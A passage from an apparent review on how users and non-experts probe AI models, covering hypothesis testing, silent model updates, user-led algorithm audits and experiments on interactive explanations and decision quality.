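Participants spent 83% of their time on the comparison page, and 74% of their 164 reports compared different prompts. No group worked without the page, so the study didn't test whether it helped participants find more problems. The tool also suggested paired examples, such as professional and unprofessional hairstyles, and one participant went straight from that example to a report on professional and unprofessional head shots.

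Image generators also vary from run to run, so one poor set of pictures may be due to chance. Deng and colleagues had 84 other people review the reports, and on average 80% of the reviewers agreed that they could understand why the reporter found the images harmful. This agreement measures how well participants explained a problem. Finding out whether the problem occurs regularly would require generating many sets of images from both prompts and having people rate their quality without knowing which prompt produced them.

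### Do users notice when a model changes?

Users can also compare two models without knowing it. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as a change to an AI system that materially affects users' experience and that the provider doesn't publicly disclose. The provider may keep the same underlying model but change the safety filter or the rules that decide which model answers a request.

Vasilyev found three shifts of this kind during his 30 days, none obvious to a user. On 27 September 2026 Mistral changed its chatbot's interface, mainly by renaming an option. From that day the chatbot's comments on the presidential actions were about three times as long, and its stated confidence in its scores fell by about one point on a five-point scale. Mistral had mentioned the new interface in its release notes, but did not state in its documentation which model the chatbot now used. On six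 days, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments and gave a different date for the end of its training data. Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores on five days, and Vasilyev could not find out why.

Someone who tried a prompt on Mistral on 26 September and an edited version on 28 September would probably have mistaken the effect of the provider's change for the effect of the edit. Alternating between the two prompts on the same day greatly reduces this risk.

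Mohanty and colleagues tested whether people notice such a change. After every search but the first, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous search. They were right in 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons, about what guessing would achieve. They reported a change slightly more often when the model had stayed the same (62%) than when it had changed (57%).

Participants had clear clues, since the old model returned an average of 378 results per search and the new one 20, and the screen displayed the counts for both searches. They instead relied mainly on how accurate the results seemed. But nearly every search used a different photo, so a participant who saw worse matches could not tell whether the model or a harder face was the cause. Even without knowing which model was which, participants rated the new model's better results as more accurate, giving it an average of 34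 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 18 for the old one.

People react strongly to changes they know about. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions about major model releases, found that users saw the releases as changes to a familiar system that affected their trust and even their emotional attachment. But the companies had announced these releases, so the reactions don't show that users would have noticed the changes on their own.

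In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues told ten regular users of a photo-identification website that a new model was available and let them switch between the old and new models on the same photo. Participants preferred the new model for 54 photos and the old one for 27, and chose both for 19. Some participants still saw little difference between the models. Their explanations often conflicted, and some were wrong. For example, one participant thought the old model was slower because it returned more results, although both took the same time.

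## When a comparison tests a hypothesis

The participant who thought the old photo-search model was slower could have checked by timing a few searches. Trying things out is a good way to arrive at an explanation. Finding out whether the explanation is true takes a test, in which the user:

- states a hypothesis about the model;
- predicts the output before the run;
- names a rival hypothesis that predicts a different output;
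- decides which result would count against the first hypothesis.

Suppose a third lender reveals only its model's decision on each application. It refuses a 23-year-old who has missed two payments. She thinks the model might penalise missed payments, or it might penalise applicants under 25. The refusal fits both explanations, so she can't use it to choose between them.

If she changes her age to 40 and leaves the missed payments alone, the first hypothesis predicts another refusal and the second predicts an approval. She should write these predictions down before she runs the model, because afterwards she could make almost any result fit. If the model approves the 40-year-old, she might decide that it does penalise missed payments, but not for older people. That could be true, but it is a new hypothesis and needs a new test.

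### How much one result should count

Predictions about a model are rarely certain. A high income might outweigh the missed payments, and a language model might give a different verdict on the next run. The applicant can allow for this by estimating how probable a result would be under each hypothesis and dividing one probability by the other:

likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the result if the second is true

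She could enter the details of a friend who is 22 and has missed three payments, or her own details with the age changed to 40. The table gives her estimates for both tests.

| Test | Chance of refusal if the model penalises missed payments | Chance of refusal if it penalises under-25s | Ratio if refused | Ratio if approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, aged 22 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Herself, aged 40 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.11 |

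To update her odds, she multiplies them by the ratio. If she starts by thinking the two hypotheses are equally likely, a refusal for the friend raises her confidence in the missed-payments hypothesis from 50% to 53%, while a refusal at age 40 raises it to 90%. She would need 19 refusals like the friend's to reach 90%, even if each were independent evidence. An approval for the friend would be more informative than a refusal, since it would make the age hypothesis twice as likely as the missed-payments hypothesis, but she expects a refusal under either hypothesis.

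The probabilities are her own guesses, and somebody else might choose different ones. Guessing is still worthwhile, because if the two numbers are similar, she knows before the run that she will learn little from the test.

A likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses that go into it. If the model refused her because her income was too low, it would also refuse her at 40. So the result that favours missed payments over age by nine to one fits low income at least as well as it fits missed payments.

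### Testing the cases one expects to fit

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2-4-6 and told them they followed a hidden rule. To discover the rule, people proposed other sequences of three numbers, and the experimenter said whether each one followed it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspected "numbers that go up by two" might propose 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, hear "yes" both times and become more confident of the wrong answer. Proposing 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake.

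*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises Wason's results. Only six people got the rule right at their first announcement, though 21 found it eventually. Before that announcement, the six averaged 1.79 proposals that contradicted their current hypothesis for each one that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for the others. The six may have been better at puzzles in general, so the difference doesn't prove that their choice of tests helped them.

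Psychologists often cite the task as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987) disagreed with part of this reading. They used the term "positive test strategy" for trying cases that one expects to fit the rule, and argued that it is often sensible because such a case may turn out not to fit. If the hidden rule had been "numbers that go up by two" and someone had guessed "any increasing numbers", 1-2-3 would have been a positive test, and the answer would have been "no".

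The strategy is also efficient when the outcome is rare. Suppose a lender refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants, and a user believes that these are the 50 who have missed three or more payments. In fact, the lender refuses only 25 of the applicants with missed payments, along with 25 others. Testing a random applicant from the 50 with missed payments has a 50% chance of exposing the mistake, compared with less than 3% for one of the other 950.

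Positive tests can't expose the error when the true rule is broader than the hypothesis, as it was in Wason's task. If a user believes that a model refuses people under 25 who have missed payments, but it actually refuses anyone who has missed payments, every positive test will give the result the user expects. Only an older applicant with missed payments would reveal that age is irrelevant. A positive test is still useful if the rival hypothesis predicts a different result. For example, the applicant's run at age 40 was a positive test of the missed-payments hypothesis, and it had a ratio of nine.

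### One change at a time, and when that fails

The applicant could also set her age to 40 and clear her missed payments in the same run. If the model then approved her, she would know that at least one of the changes mattered, but not which, so the usual rule is to change one thing at a time. This works well when a single input is responsible for the decision, but the model might follow any of the rules below.

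| Possible rule | 23, two missed payments | 40, two missed payments | 23, none missed | 40, none missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse for missed payments | Refused | Refused | Approved | Approved |
| Refuse if under 25 | Refused | Approved | Refused | Approved |
| Refuse only if both apply | Refused | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Refuse if either applies | Refused | Refused | Refused | Approved |
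| Ignore both; refuse for low income | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The middle columns show her two single changes, which together identify the first three rules but can't separate the last two. If either missed payments or youth is enough for a refusal, the model will still refuse when she removes only one, because the other remains, and she would conclude that it ignores both. She has to make both changes at once to find out that it uses both.

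The starting profile matters too. Changing one detail at a time for a 40-year-old with a clean record, whom the model had approved, would reveal the "either" rule, since each change would lead to a refusal, but would miss the "both" rule, since neither change alone would have any effect.

Jhaveri and colleagues used a children's puzzle from developmental psychology that has the same difficulty. A machine turns on when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. In one version, all the blickets must be on the machine at once, so someone who tried each object alone would never see it turn on.

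### Do people look for evidence against their own ideas?

In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) watched six employees of a large technology company look for faults in commercial language systems. Three tested a program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral, and three tested a question-answering bot. Each worked alone for 30 minutes with AdaTest++, a tool in which a language model writes test sentences on request. All six had used language models before, and five had professional experience of machine learning.

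Participants in a study by Rastogi and colleagues found a fault about every 70 seconds, but they sometimes neglected evidence that could have contradicted their explanations. One participant suspected the program of bias against Mormons and asked the tool for sentences that expressed such bias. The program could have labeled those sentences "negative" simply because they were hostile. Rastogi and colleagues point out that the participant should also have looked at unbiased sentences about Mormons, to see whether the mention of Mormons made a difference. It would also have been useful to compare these with the same neutral sentences about another religion.

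Two participants were looking for simple arithmetic questions that the bot got wrong, and didn't save the ones it got right. Participants were told to find failures, so they had little reason to record successes, though over the whole session they saved about as many passing tests as failing ones. A list of failures is enough for a developer who wants to fix them, but it can't support a general claim that the bot is bad at arithmetic, because ten saved errors might come from 12 questions or from 200.

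One of these two people designed a better test of another idea, that the bot makes up proofs. This participant asked it to prove some statements known to be true and some known to be false.

Rastogi and colleagues had earlier interviewed six researchers who study the harms of algorithms, and forming and testing hypotheses was an important part of all their work. One researcher noticed that a program had labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that a cheerful first half causes this kind of error. That sentence suggested the hypothesis, so it can't also be used to test it. Another possible explanation is that the word "married" outweighs everything else. Swapping the two halves would distinguish the two explanations. If the first half determines the label, the label should change to negative, but if "married" does, it should stay positive.

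### Choosing the evidence or watching a fixed selection

In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) studied a program that had learned by trial and error to drive a simulated car. Their tool has drop-down menus that let users request video clips of the program's driving, such as clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. They first gave 40 people recruited online, with no background in logic, six multiple-choice questions about such requests. After excluding two people who had finished suspiciously fast, they found that around 90% of participants answered correctly on each of four questions, where guessing would give 25%.

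In a second study, thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to find out what triggered a fault in the car. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car below it on the screen, and then it began trying to crash. Everyone first saw two clips of the fault and suggested possible triggers. To check their suggestions, eight students then used the menus, and the other five watched a fixed series of 40 clips that software had selected as important.

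| | Menus (8 people) | Fixed clips (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger among first suggestions | 2 | 4 |
| Revised their suggestions | 6 | 1 |
| Exact trigger as final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average final score (out of 3) | 1.88 | 1.4 |

The group with fixed clips started well ahead. Four of the five had the right trigger among their first suggestions, but three of them later gave it up for an answer that was only partly right. Several complained that they couldn't find the clips they needed. One said that even 100 videos would not help "because I need to refute".

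One participant who used the menus tested nearly all the possible combinations. They requested clips of the car in lane 2 above another car, then in other lanes above another car, and finally in lane 2 with no car below. The fault occurred only when the car was both in lane 2 and above another car, so someone who had checked the two conditions separately could easily have identified only one of them.

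Thirteen people are too few for a statistical comparison, and one of the tool's makers sat with each of them. The menus also only retrieved recordings, so users could not put the car into a situation of their choice and hold everything else constant, as they could in a what-if test. Choosing the evidence didn't always help. One menu user became more confident of a partly correct answer, which Amitai and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias.

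### Thinking of something else to test

People can only test a rival hypothesis if someone thinks of it. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) presents Weaver, a tool to help them think of more. The user enters a topic such as "climate change", and a language model generates related concepts by answering questions about the topic's types, causes, locations and so on. Weaver then shows a few of these concepts, chosen to be relevant but different from one another.

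Twenty graduate students used ChatGPT to judge whether texts were for or against a position, and looked for cases it got wrong. Each student spent 30 minutes testing one topic with Weaver and 30 minutes testing another without it. The topics were feminism and climate change, and the order varied. With Weaver, students identified 57.6% more concepts worth testing. When Yang and colleagues grouped similar concepts, they found that students had covered 47.7% more groups with Weaver.

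Part of this increase is unsurprising, since picking a concept from a list is easier than inventing one. Participants found about 11 errors in ChatGPT's answers whether or not they used Weaver. Yang and colleagues expect that people using Weaver would find more errors in a longer session, because people without it would run out of ideas, but they did not test this.

Weaver's suggestions also influenced which topics people considered. Participants with Weaver rarely considered science and engineering as a topic within feminism, although those without it often did. Weaver's lists included 87% of the feminism concepts and 91% of the climate-change concepts that participants had thought of unaided. The missing concepts included some combinations, such as the use of fossil fuels in developing countries, whose two parts users would have had to combine themselves.

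### Groups of users without a tool

People also test systems together without special software. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collected 15 cases in which users had investigated harmful behaviour they came across in ordinary use.

In September 2020, Twitter users suspected that the program that cropped their photos favoured white faces. One of them posted a tall image with the white senator Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody then suggested that the program might prefer red, since McConnell was wearing a red tie and Obama a blue one. If so, swapping the ties should have made the preview show Obama. It still showed McConnell, which counted against that explanation. The two men differ in many other ways, so this pair of pictures couldn't establish that skin colour was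 the reason. Other users tried different people, backgrounds, contrast levels, cartoon characters and dogs.

Booking.com guests who had hated a hotel gave it the lowest mark for every item and expected a total of 0 or 1 out of 10. The site gave the hotel 2.5, which ruled out their assumption that the scale started at 0 or 1. Guests couldn't talk to each other on the site, so they tried different combinations of marks on their own and reported the problem in their reviews. They suggested several reasons for the higher minimum, including a deliberate attempt to flatter poor hotels and a simple error. Their tests couldn't show which reason was right, because both would produce the same minimum. Booking.com later lowered it to 1.

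From about 2011, many small-business owners reported on a forum that Yelp's filter hid their good reviews after they declined to buy advertising. Others replied that the filter targeted reviewers who looked fake, such as those with no profile picture and few friends. A business that declined to advertise and had many such reviewers would lose good reviews under either explanation. Owners who had declined and lost nothing also had little reason to join the discussion. A better test would have compared businesses that bought advertising with businesses that didn't but had similar reviewers.

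The Yelp complaints led to many lawsuits. These failed, which Shen and colleagues attribute to a lack of scientific evidence. The complaints still drew far more publicity than the Booking.com case, in which users were right. Shen and colleagues found their cases largely through news reports and social media, so we can't tell from these cases how often groups of users reach a correct conclusion.

### Can a language model choose the tests?

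AdaTest++ and Weaver both rely on a language model for suggestions, and a user could also ask a chatbot what to try next. Jhaveri and colleagues examined how well language models choose tests. They gave a version of Wason's task to 11 configurations of language models, running some models both with and without a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning first. Each configuration played 80 games, with up to 45 tests per game.

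All 11 models proposed more tests that agreed with their current hypothesis than tests that contradicted it. They found the rule in between 6% and 73% of games, and those that proposed more contradicting tests tended to do better. The hidden rules were generally broad, which is when agreeing tests work worst, so favoring them might do less harm elsewhere. Success also didn't depend only on contradicting tests. With written reasoning, one model's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio of contradicting to agreeing tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

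Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. With the first, the model has to take a property of its last test and propose something opposite. With the second, it has to find two rules, one for the sequences that fit and one for those that don't. In the six configurations with written reasoning, the instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. In the other five, the first instruction helped slightly and the second hurt slightly. The newest model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, did best, so current models may have less of a problem.

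No one in this study used a language model to investigate another AI system, but the results suggest how to ask one for help. "Help me check whether the lender penalises missed payments" encourages the model to suggest more applicants with missed payments. It is probably better to ask for a profile for which the two hypotheses predict different decisions. Some decision aids similarly present evidence for and against each possibility. The user can check any suggestion before running it by estimating the two probabilities.

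It may also help to generate the test questions with a different model from the one being tested. In the AdaTest++ study, GPT-3 both powered the question-answering bot and wrote many of the questions for it. The study still found errors, but a model that has learned something false may not generate the question that would expose it.

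## What non-experts learn, and whether they decide better

Many of the careful testers described so far already knew something about AI. A nurse or a loan applicant may know a great deal about patients or household budgets and have no training in machine learning. Studies of what such non-experts gain from trying out a model measure four different things:

- *Objective understanding* is how well people predict the model's outputs.
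- *Self-reported understanding* is how well they say they understand the model.
- *Trust* is their willingness to rely on the model. Researchers ask about it in a questionnaire or watch whether people follow the model's advice.
- *Decision quality* is how accurate people's own judgements are when they have the model's help.

An improvement in one doesn't guarantee an improvement in the others. A doctor who had tried many profiles on the pneumonia model might be able to say exactly how far a history of asthma lowers the predicted risk. Her objective understanding would be excellent, but if she also trusted the model, she might send home patients who needed urgent care. Her decisions would improve if what she had learned made her distrust the model.

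### A quiz about an admissions model

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested whether interactive tools improve understanding. In August 2018 they recruited 202 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Of the remaining 199, 70% said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. The model sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Like the loan formula, it was a weighted sum, but with 15 inputs, including test scores and grades. The researchers trained it on 100 invented student profiles that two of them had graded by hand.

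Each participant received one of five versions at random. In the two interactive versions, people could change any value in a student's profile and see the model's new decision. In the two static versions, they could only browse a fixed set of profiles and decisions. One interactive and one static version showed the model's workings in a bar chart of how much each input added to the total. The fifth version, given to a control group, showed only a list of the inputs.

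Everybody then answered 12 questions about the model. In five, they predicted its decision about a profile or chose which of three applicants had the best chance. In four others, they chose which of several changes would help an applicant most, such as a higher score in the verbal or mathematical part of an entrance exam.

In any quiz of this kind, people can answer some questions correctly without having learned anything from the tool. Most would guess, for example, that better grades help an applicant. For the other three questions, Cheng and colleagues therefore hid the names of three inputs. They asked, for instance, what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70. Participants had no prior beliefs about such an input, so they could only guess or rely on what they had seen the model do.

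The table shows the average for each group, calculated from the effects that Cheng and colleagues report.

| Version | Correct answers (out of 12) | Minutes spent | Own rating of understanding (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Static, workings hidden | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Static, workings shown | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Interactive, workings hidden | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| Interactive, workings shown | 7.5 | 11.9 | 5.4 |

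Cheng and colleagues report that people using the interactive versions gave about two more correct answers (2.06) than people using the static ones, and took 4.75 minutes longer. They report a gain of about one correct answer (1.09) from showing the workings. The averages in the table give smaller differences of 1.5 to 1.8 answers and a little over four minutes for interactivity, and 0.6 to 0.8 answers for showing the workings. The published figures seem to come from an analysis that counted the control group as a static version with hidden workings, since pooling those two groups reproduces the figures almost exactly. The interactive versions still did clearly better, but the static version with hidden workings did so little better than the control that the difference could easily be due to chance.

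Even the best group answered more than a third of the questions wrong, although the model only adds up its inputs. The study does not show how well people would do with a model whose inputs interact.

### Learning the model or looking up the answer

It isn't clear whether participants could still use the interface during the quiz. Cheng and colleagues write that participants explored it "and then completed a survey", which suggests they could not, but the paper also reports how long people spent using the interfaces to answer the questions.

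The difference matters because participants with an interactive version open could enter a profile from the quiz and read off the decision, which those with a static version could not do. Part of the interactive groups' advantage could therefore have come from looking up answers, especially since participants earned a bonus for correct ones. Average scores were about seven out of 12, so few participants can have looked up every answer. To measure what people had learned, researchers would need to close the interface before the quiz and ideally repeat the quiz a few days later.

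Looking things up is still useful to an applicant who has the tool at home and wants to know what the model would do with a better exam score. It is less useful to someone who has to remember how the model behaves, such as an admissions officer discussing a rejection with a student.

### Feeling that one understands

The control group saw only a list of inputs and got 39% of the answers right, yet rated its own understanding at 4.7 out of 7, above the middle of the scale. The interactive versions raised both the ratings and the scores. Showing how the model worked raised the scores but had no clear effect on the ratings. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the bar chart made people aware of how complicated the model was, so they felt less sure even though they knew more.

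People with more technical experience rated their understanding higher but did not score higher, while those with a university degree got about one more answer right without rating their understanding any higher. A company that checks its explanations by asking customers whether they understood them could therefore misjudge whether they did.

Cheng and colleagues found no sign that less educated or less technical participants gained less from the tools. But each group had only about 40 people, so the experiment could have missed a considerable difference.

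The four versions differed from the control in trust by at most 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, which is within the range of chance. In their comments, some participants objected to a machine making such decisions at all, an objection that more detail about its weights would not answer. One said the "mystery variables", the model's unnamed inputs, made full trust impossible. All five groups knew about these inputs, so the inputs can't explain why trust was similar across groups, but they may have lowered trust in general.

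### Decisions made with a what-if console

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, asked people to make decisions with a model's help, which Cheng and colleagues had not done. They ran three tasks, each with 1,296 online participants. Two used records of real defendants in the United States. In one, participants predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, and in the other, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third task, they read a short biography and chose the person's profession from a list of five. The models were again linear.

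Participants practised on a few examples and then judged 20 cases. Static help consisted of the model's prediction, with colours that showed which inputs or words counted for or against it. Interactive help added a what-if console, in which people could use sliders and menus to change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see the new prediction. Liu and colleagues compared six combinations:

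| Help during practice | Help while judging |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Static | None |
| Static | Static |
| Interactive | None |
| Interactive | Static |
| Interactive | Interactive |

Half of the 20 cases resembled the model's training data. The other half came from a group missing from that data, either younger defendants or shorter biographies. Liu and colleagues expected people to be better at spotting the model's mistakes on these unfamiliar cases. The next table shows how often participants without help and the model alone were right.

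| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The what-if console did not make people more accurate than static help in any of the tasks. In the professions task, people did better on familiar cases when they had either kind of help while judging. In the two tasks about defendants, none of the six combinations was significantly better than another.

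The console also did not make people more critical. Those who used it followed the model's wrong predictions about as often as those with static help. In the pre-trial task, people who had the console throughout agreed with the model more often when it was wrong than when it was right, at least on familiar cases.

In both tasks about defendants, participants who had the console while judging were nevertheless more likely to call the help useful than those with static help. There was no clear difference in the professions task. Sessions with the interactive versions took about 12 minutes, compared with seven for the others. An evaluation based only on users' opinions would have favored the console, even though it did not improve their decisions.

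### Why understanding may not improve decisions

These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because a person can know how a model responds without knowing when it is wrong. The pre-trial model, for example, was right in 68.4% of familiar cases, so anyone who always followed it would be right equally often. Someone who overruled one prediction in five without being able to tell right predictions from wrong ones would be right in 0.8 × 68.4 + 0.2 × 31.6 = 61.0% of cases.

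The model's right predictions are about 2.2 times as common as its wrong ones (68.4% versus 31.6%). To do better than the model, people therefore have to overrule a share of its wrong predictions that is more than about 2.2 times the share of right ones they overrule. Somebody who overruled 10% of the right predictions and 30% of the wrong ones would be right 71.0% of the time.

A what-if console gives people little help with this. Changing a defendant's age from 30 to 40 shows how much age affects the model's prediction, but not whether this defendant will appear in court. The user needs other information, such as a fact about the defendant that the model lacks, or a good reason to think the model handles a certain kind of case badly.

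Users may believe they have a good reason to overrule a model when they don't. Before the main experiment, Liu and colleagues watched 15 students try out the tasks on video calls. One was puzzled that the pre-trial model treated a violent offence as a sign that the defendant would comply, and thought it should be the opposite. Liu and colleagues suggest that the pattern could be real, since people accused of serious crimes may be especially careful while awaiting trial. A student who overruled the model whenever it used this pattern might have overruled good predictions.

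The console may also have drawn attention to the wrong inputs. After the tasks about defendants, participants named the three inputs that had most influenced their own decisions. In the pre-trial task, those who had used the console at some stage named age and type of offence more often, and prior convictions less often, than those who had only static help. Yet prior convictions were among the three inputs most closely related to the outcome. In the reoffending task, console users named race and sex more often.

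Liu and colleagues worry that interactive tools may reinforce prejudices people already have. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the analysis was exploratory and relied on people's own accounts of what influenced them. Race was also one of the three inputs most closely related to the outcome in the reoffending data, so some participants may have noticed a real pattern in the data. Even so, Liu and colleagues say that a system in actual use should leave out race and gender.

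### How people use the controls

Of the 15 students, some did not experiment with the console unless someone prompted them, while the others played with it so much that their sessions ran far over time. One student said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Another used it for the first few examples to find where the model's decision changed, and then felt no need for it. That seems a sensible way to use such a tool, though it would look like neglect in a click log.

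Liu and colleagues responded by adding a video with a worked example and a counter showing how many cases people had used the console on. These may have encouraged people to use the console, but neither taught them how to choose a test that distinguishes between explanations. The disappointing results of the main experiment therefore apply to people who had a console and a short tutorial, and people who had learned to test hypotheses might have done better.

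*Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) examines closely how people use the controls. In the study, 24 people spent about 90 minutes each with explanations of a program that identifies birds in photographs. Some were experts in birds, machine learning or both, and some in neither, but all had links to universities or research. The explanations were mock-ups with no working model behind them, which kept them comparable but meant nobody could learn anything about a real model.

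In one version, participants could edit the photograph through six menus, each for a different part of the bird. Each menu offered the original and one alternative, such as a red or a blue wing. The screen then showed the edited bird, the new identification and a new explanation. Twenty of the 24 participants found this useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general. Some corrected their reading of a confusing chart by changing the colour of a part and seeing how the bars moved.

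Half the participants also found the editing overwhelming. Several things on the screen could change at once, and they struggled to tell which edit had caused which change. On average, participants preferred a simpler feature that named a part of the bird when they pointed at it. Their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the versions.

Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that a better design might limit users to one edit at a time. Even without that limit, participants in 61 of 72 trials often made a single edit and restored the original before trying the next. The restriction would make each result easier to interpret, but it would also hide some of the model's behaviour. Six menus with two options each produce 64 different birds, and a user limited to single edits would see only seven of them, including the original. If either a red wing or a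 red tail were enough for the model to name a certain species, and the bird had both, single edits would reveal neither cause, just as they failed with the lender that refused applicants for either youth or missed payments.

A tool could instead start with single edits and let the user choose to keep one before adding another. A list of earlier runs would also help, since users can't remember many birds at once. Panigrahi and colleagues didn't test these designs or their own suggestion. They warn that people might keep editing until the explanation matches what they already believed, and a full list of runs would at least make that visible.

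### Ranges instead of single changes

Some tools leave the testing to software and show the user a counterfactual explanation. This usually describes a single changed profile, such as our loan applicant with an income of £36,000. An interval explanation gives a range for each input. For example, it might show that the lender would approve her with an income of £36,000 to £42,000, savings of £2,000 to £3,000 and no more than two missed payments. Every combination within those limits scores at least 30, so she learns about many profiles at once and can see how much each input can vary without costing her the approval.

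In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds in an experiment run in early 2025. Their model, a random forest, estimated the price of Dutch houses from ten inputs. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so it can combine inputs in more complicated ways than the linear models in the older studies. The 236 online participants saw the model's estimates with no explanation, with a list of how much each input mattered, or with a description of what would lower the estimate by €50,000, given either as a single changed house or as ranges.

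The experiment had three stages:

- In the first 20 trials, participants saw the details of a house, the model's estimate and any explanation, and guessed the true price.
- In the next 20, they saw only the details, and guessed both the true price and the model's estimate.
- In the last 30, they chose whether to let the model estimate the price or to do it themselves.

Participants who saw ranges came closer to the true price in the first stage than those who saw no explanation. Röber and colleagues call this an improvement in "model understanding", but the true price is a fact about the house, so the result measures decision quality. In the second stage, participants guessed the model's own estimate, which is a much better measure of objective understanding, and the groups did not differ significantly. The ranges may have helped people use an estimate shown on the screen, but there is no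 evidence that people learned from them how the model worked.

Röber and colleagues write in their abstract that the results clearly show the superiority of interval explanations over the other types, which is a stronger claim than the data support. In standardised units, interval explanations reduced the error by 0.164 compared with no explanation, single changes by 0.123 and lists of important inputs by 0.097. Only the first reduction was statistically significant. The differences between the three types of explanation were small and, as the paper acknowledges, none of them was significant. A larger study might find that all three help, or that none does.

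In the last stage, people who had seen ranges let the model decide more often than the control group did. The effect disappeared when the experimenters hid three of the ten inputs, because every group relied on the model most of the time. Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so following the model was generally wise. But the experiment used the same fairly good model throughout, so it doesn't show whether people who had seen ranges would also have followed a bad one.

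Because software chose all the changes, these results are not direct evidence about users who run their own tests. They do show that a gain on one measure can easily be mistaken for a gain on another.

### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

In the studies of decision quality above, most of the help consisted of a prediction and some way of explaining it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues against starting with a recommendation, because people who have seen one tend to either fixate on it or dismiss it, and many pay little attention to the explanation. He instead proposes "evaluative AI", in which the user suggests a possible answer and the system presents evidence for and against it, without necessarily recommending anything. If the evidence is poor, the user can suggest another answer.

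Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely for the patient. If the doctor suspects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion's position and colour, some scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (an asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour). The doctor can then look at another diagnosis in the same way.

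One of Miller's arguments comes from a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph (2003). The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their initial diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. Few tools encourage people to look for evidence against a recommendation, since an explanation normally gives reasons to accept it.

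Evaluative AI resembles the hypothesis tests described earlier, but its hypotheses are about the case, such as "This patient has basal cell carcinoma." The earlier tests examine hypotheses about the model, such as "This model takes bleeding as a sign of basal cell carcinoma," which a user could test by removing the bleeding from the profile and running the model again. Evidence about the case is only as good as the patterns the model has learned. An evaluative version of the pneumonia model would list asthma as evidence that a patient was at low risk, and a doctor who carefully weighed all the evidence on the screen would still be misled unless she questioned the evidence itself.

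Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea in work published in February 2024. People recruited online judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. They saw six details of each house, such as its age, its location and the quality of construction. The model was a naive Bayes classifier, a simple type of model that treats each detail as a separate piece of evidence. For each detail, it calculates a weight of evidence:

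weight = log (probability of the detail if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the detail if it is false)

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the previous section. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. If 60% of high-priced houses have excellent construction, compared with 20% of the others, excellent construction has a weight of log 3 ≈ 1.10 in favour of a high price. If 10% of high-priced houses and 40% of the others are over 50 years old, being that old has a weight of log 0.25 ≈ −1.39. For an old house with excellent construction, the weights add up to about −0.29, which is slightly against a high price. Adding the weights is correct only if the details are independent, and older houses may be better or worse built than newer ones.

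Le and colleagues assigned participants at random to one of three groups:

- The *recommendation* group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it.
- The *explanation-only* group saw the same evidence without the prediction.
- The *hypothesis* group saw the evidence about all three price levels and no prediction.

Participants divided 100 points among the three price levels according to how likely they thought each was. Le and colleagues scored them with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a person's confidence and the result. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 70% confident gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 for a correct answer and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 for a wrong one. Unlike a simple count of correct answers, the Brier score penalises people for being confident and wrong.

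The hypothesis group made more accurate decisions than the recommendation group. It was less likely to follow the model's mistakes but slightly more likely to reject its correct predictions, though it rejected fewer of these than the explanation-only group did. Participants' written reasons suggest that the hypothesis group also relied more on the evidence and less on what they already knew about houses. This helps when the evidence is good, but with a model like the one for pneumonia, the doctor's best protection against the model's errors is her own knowledge.

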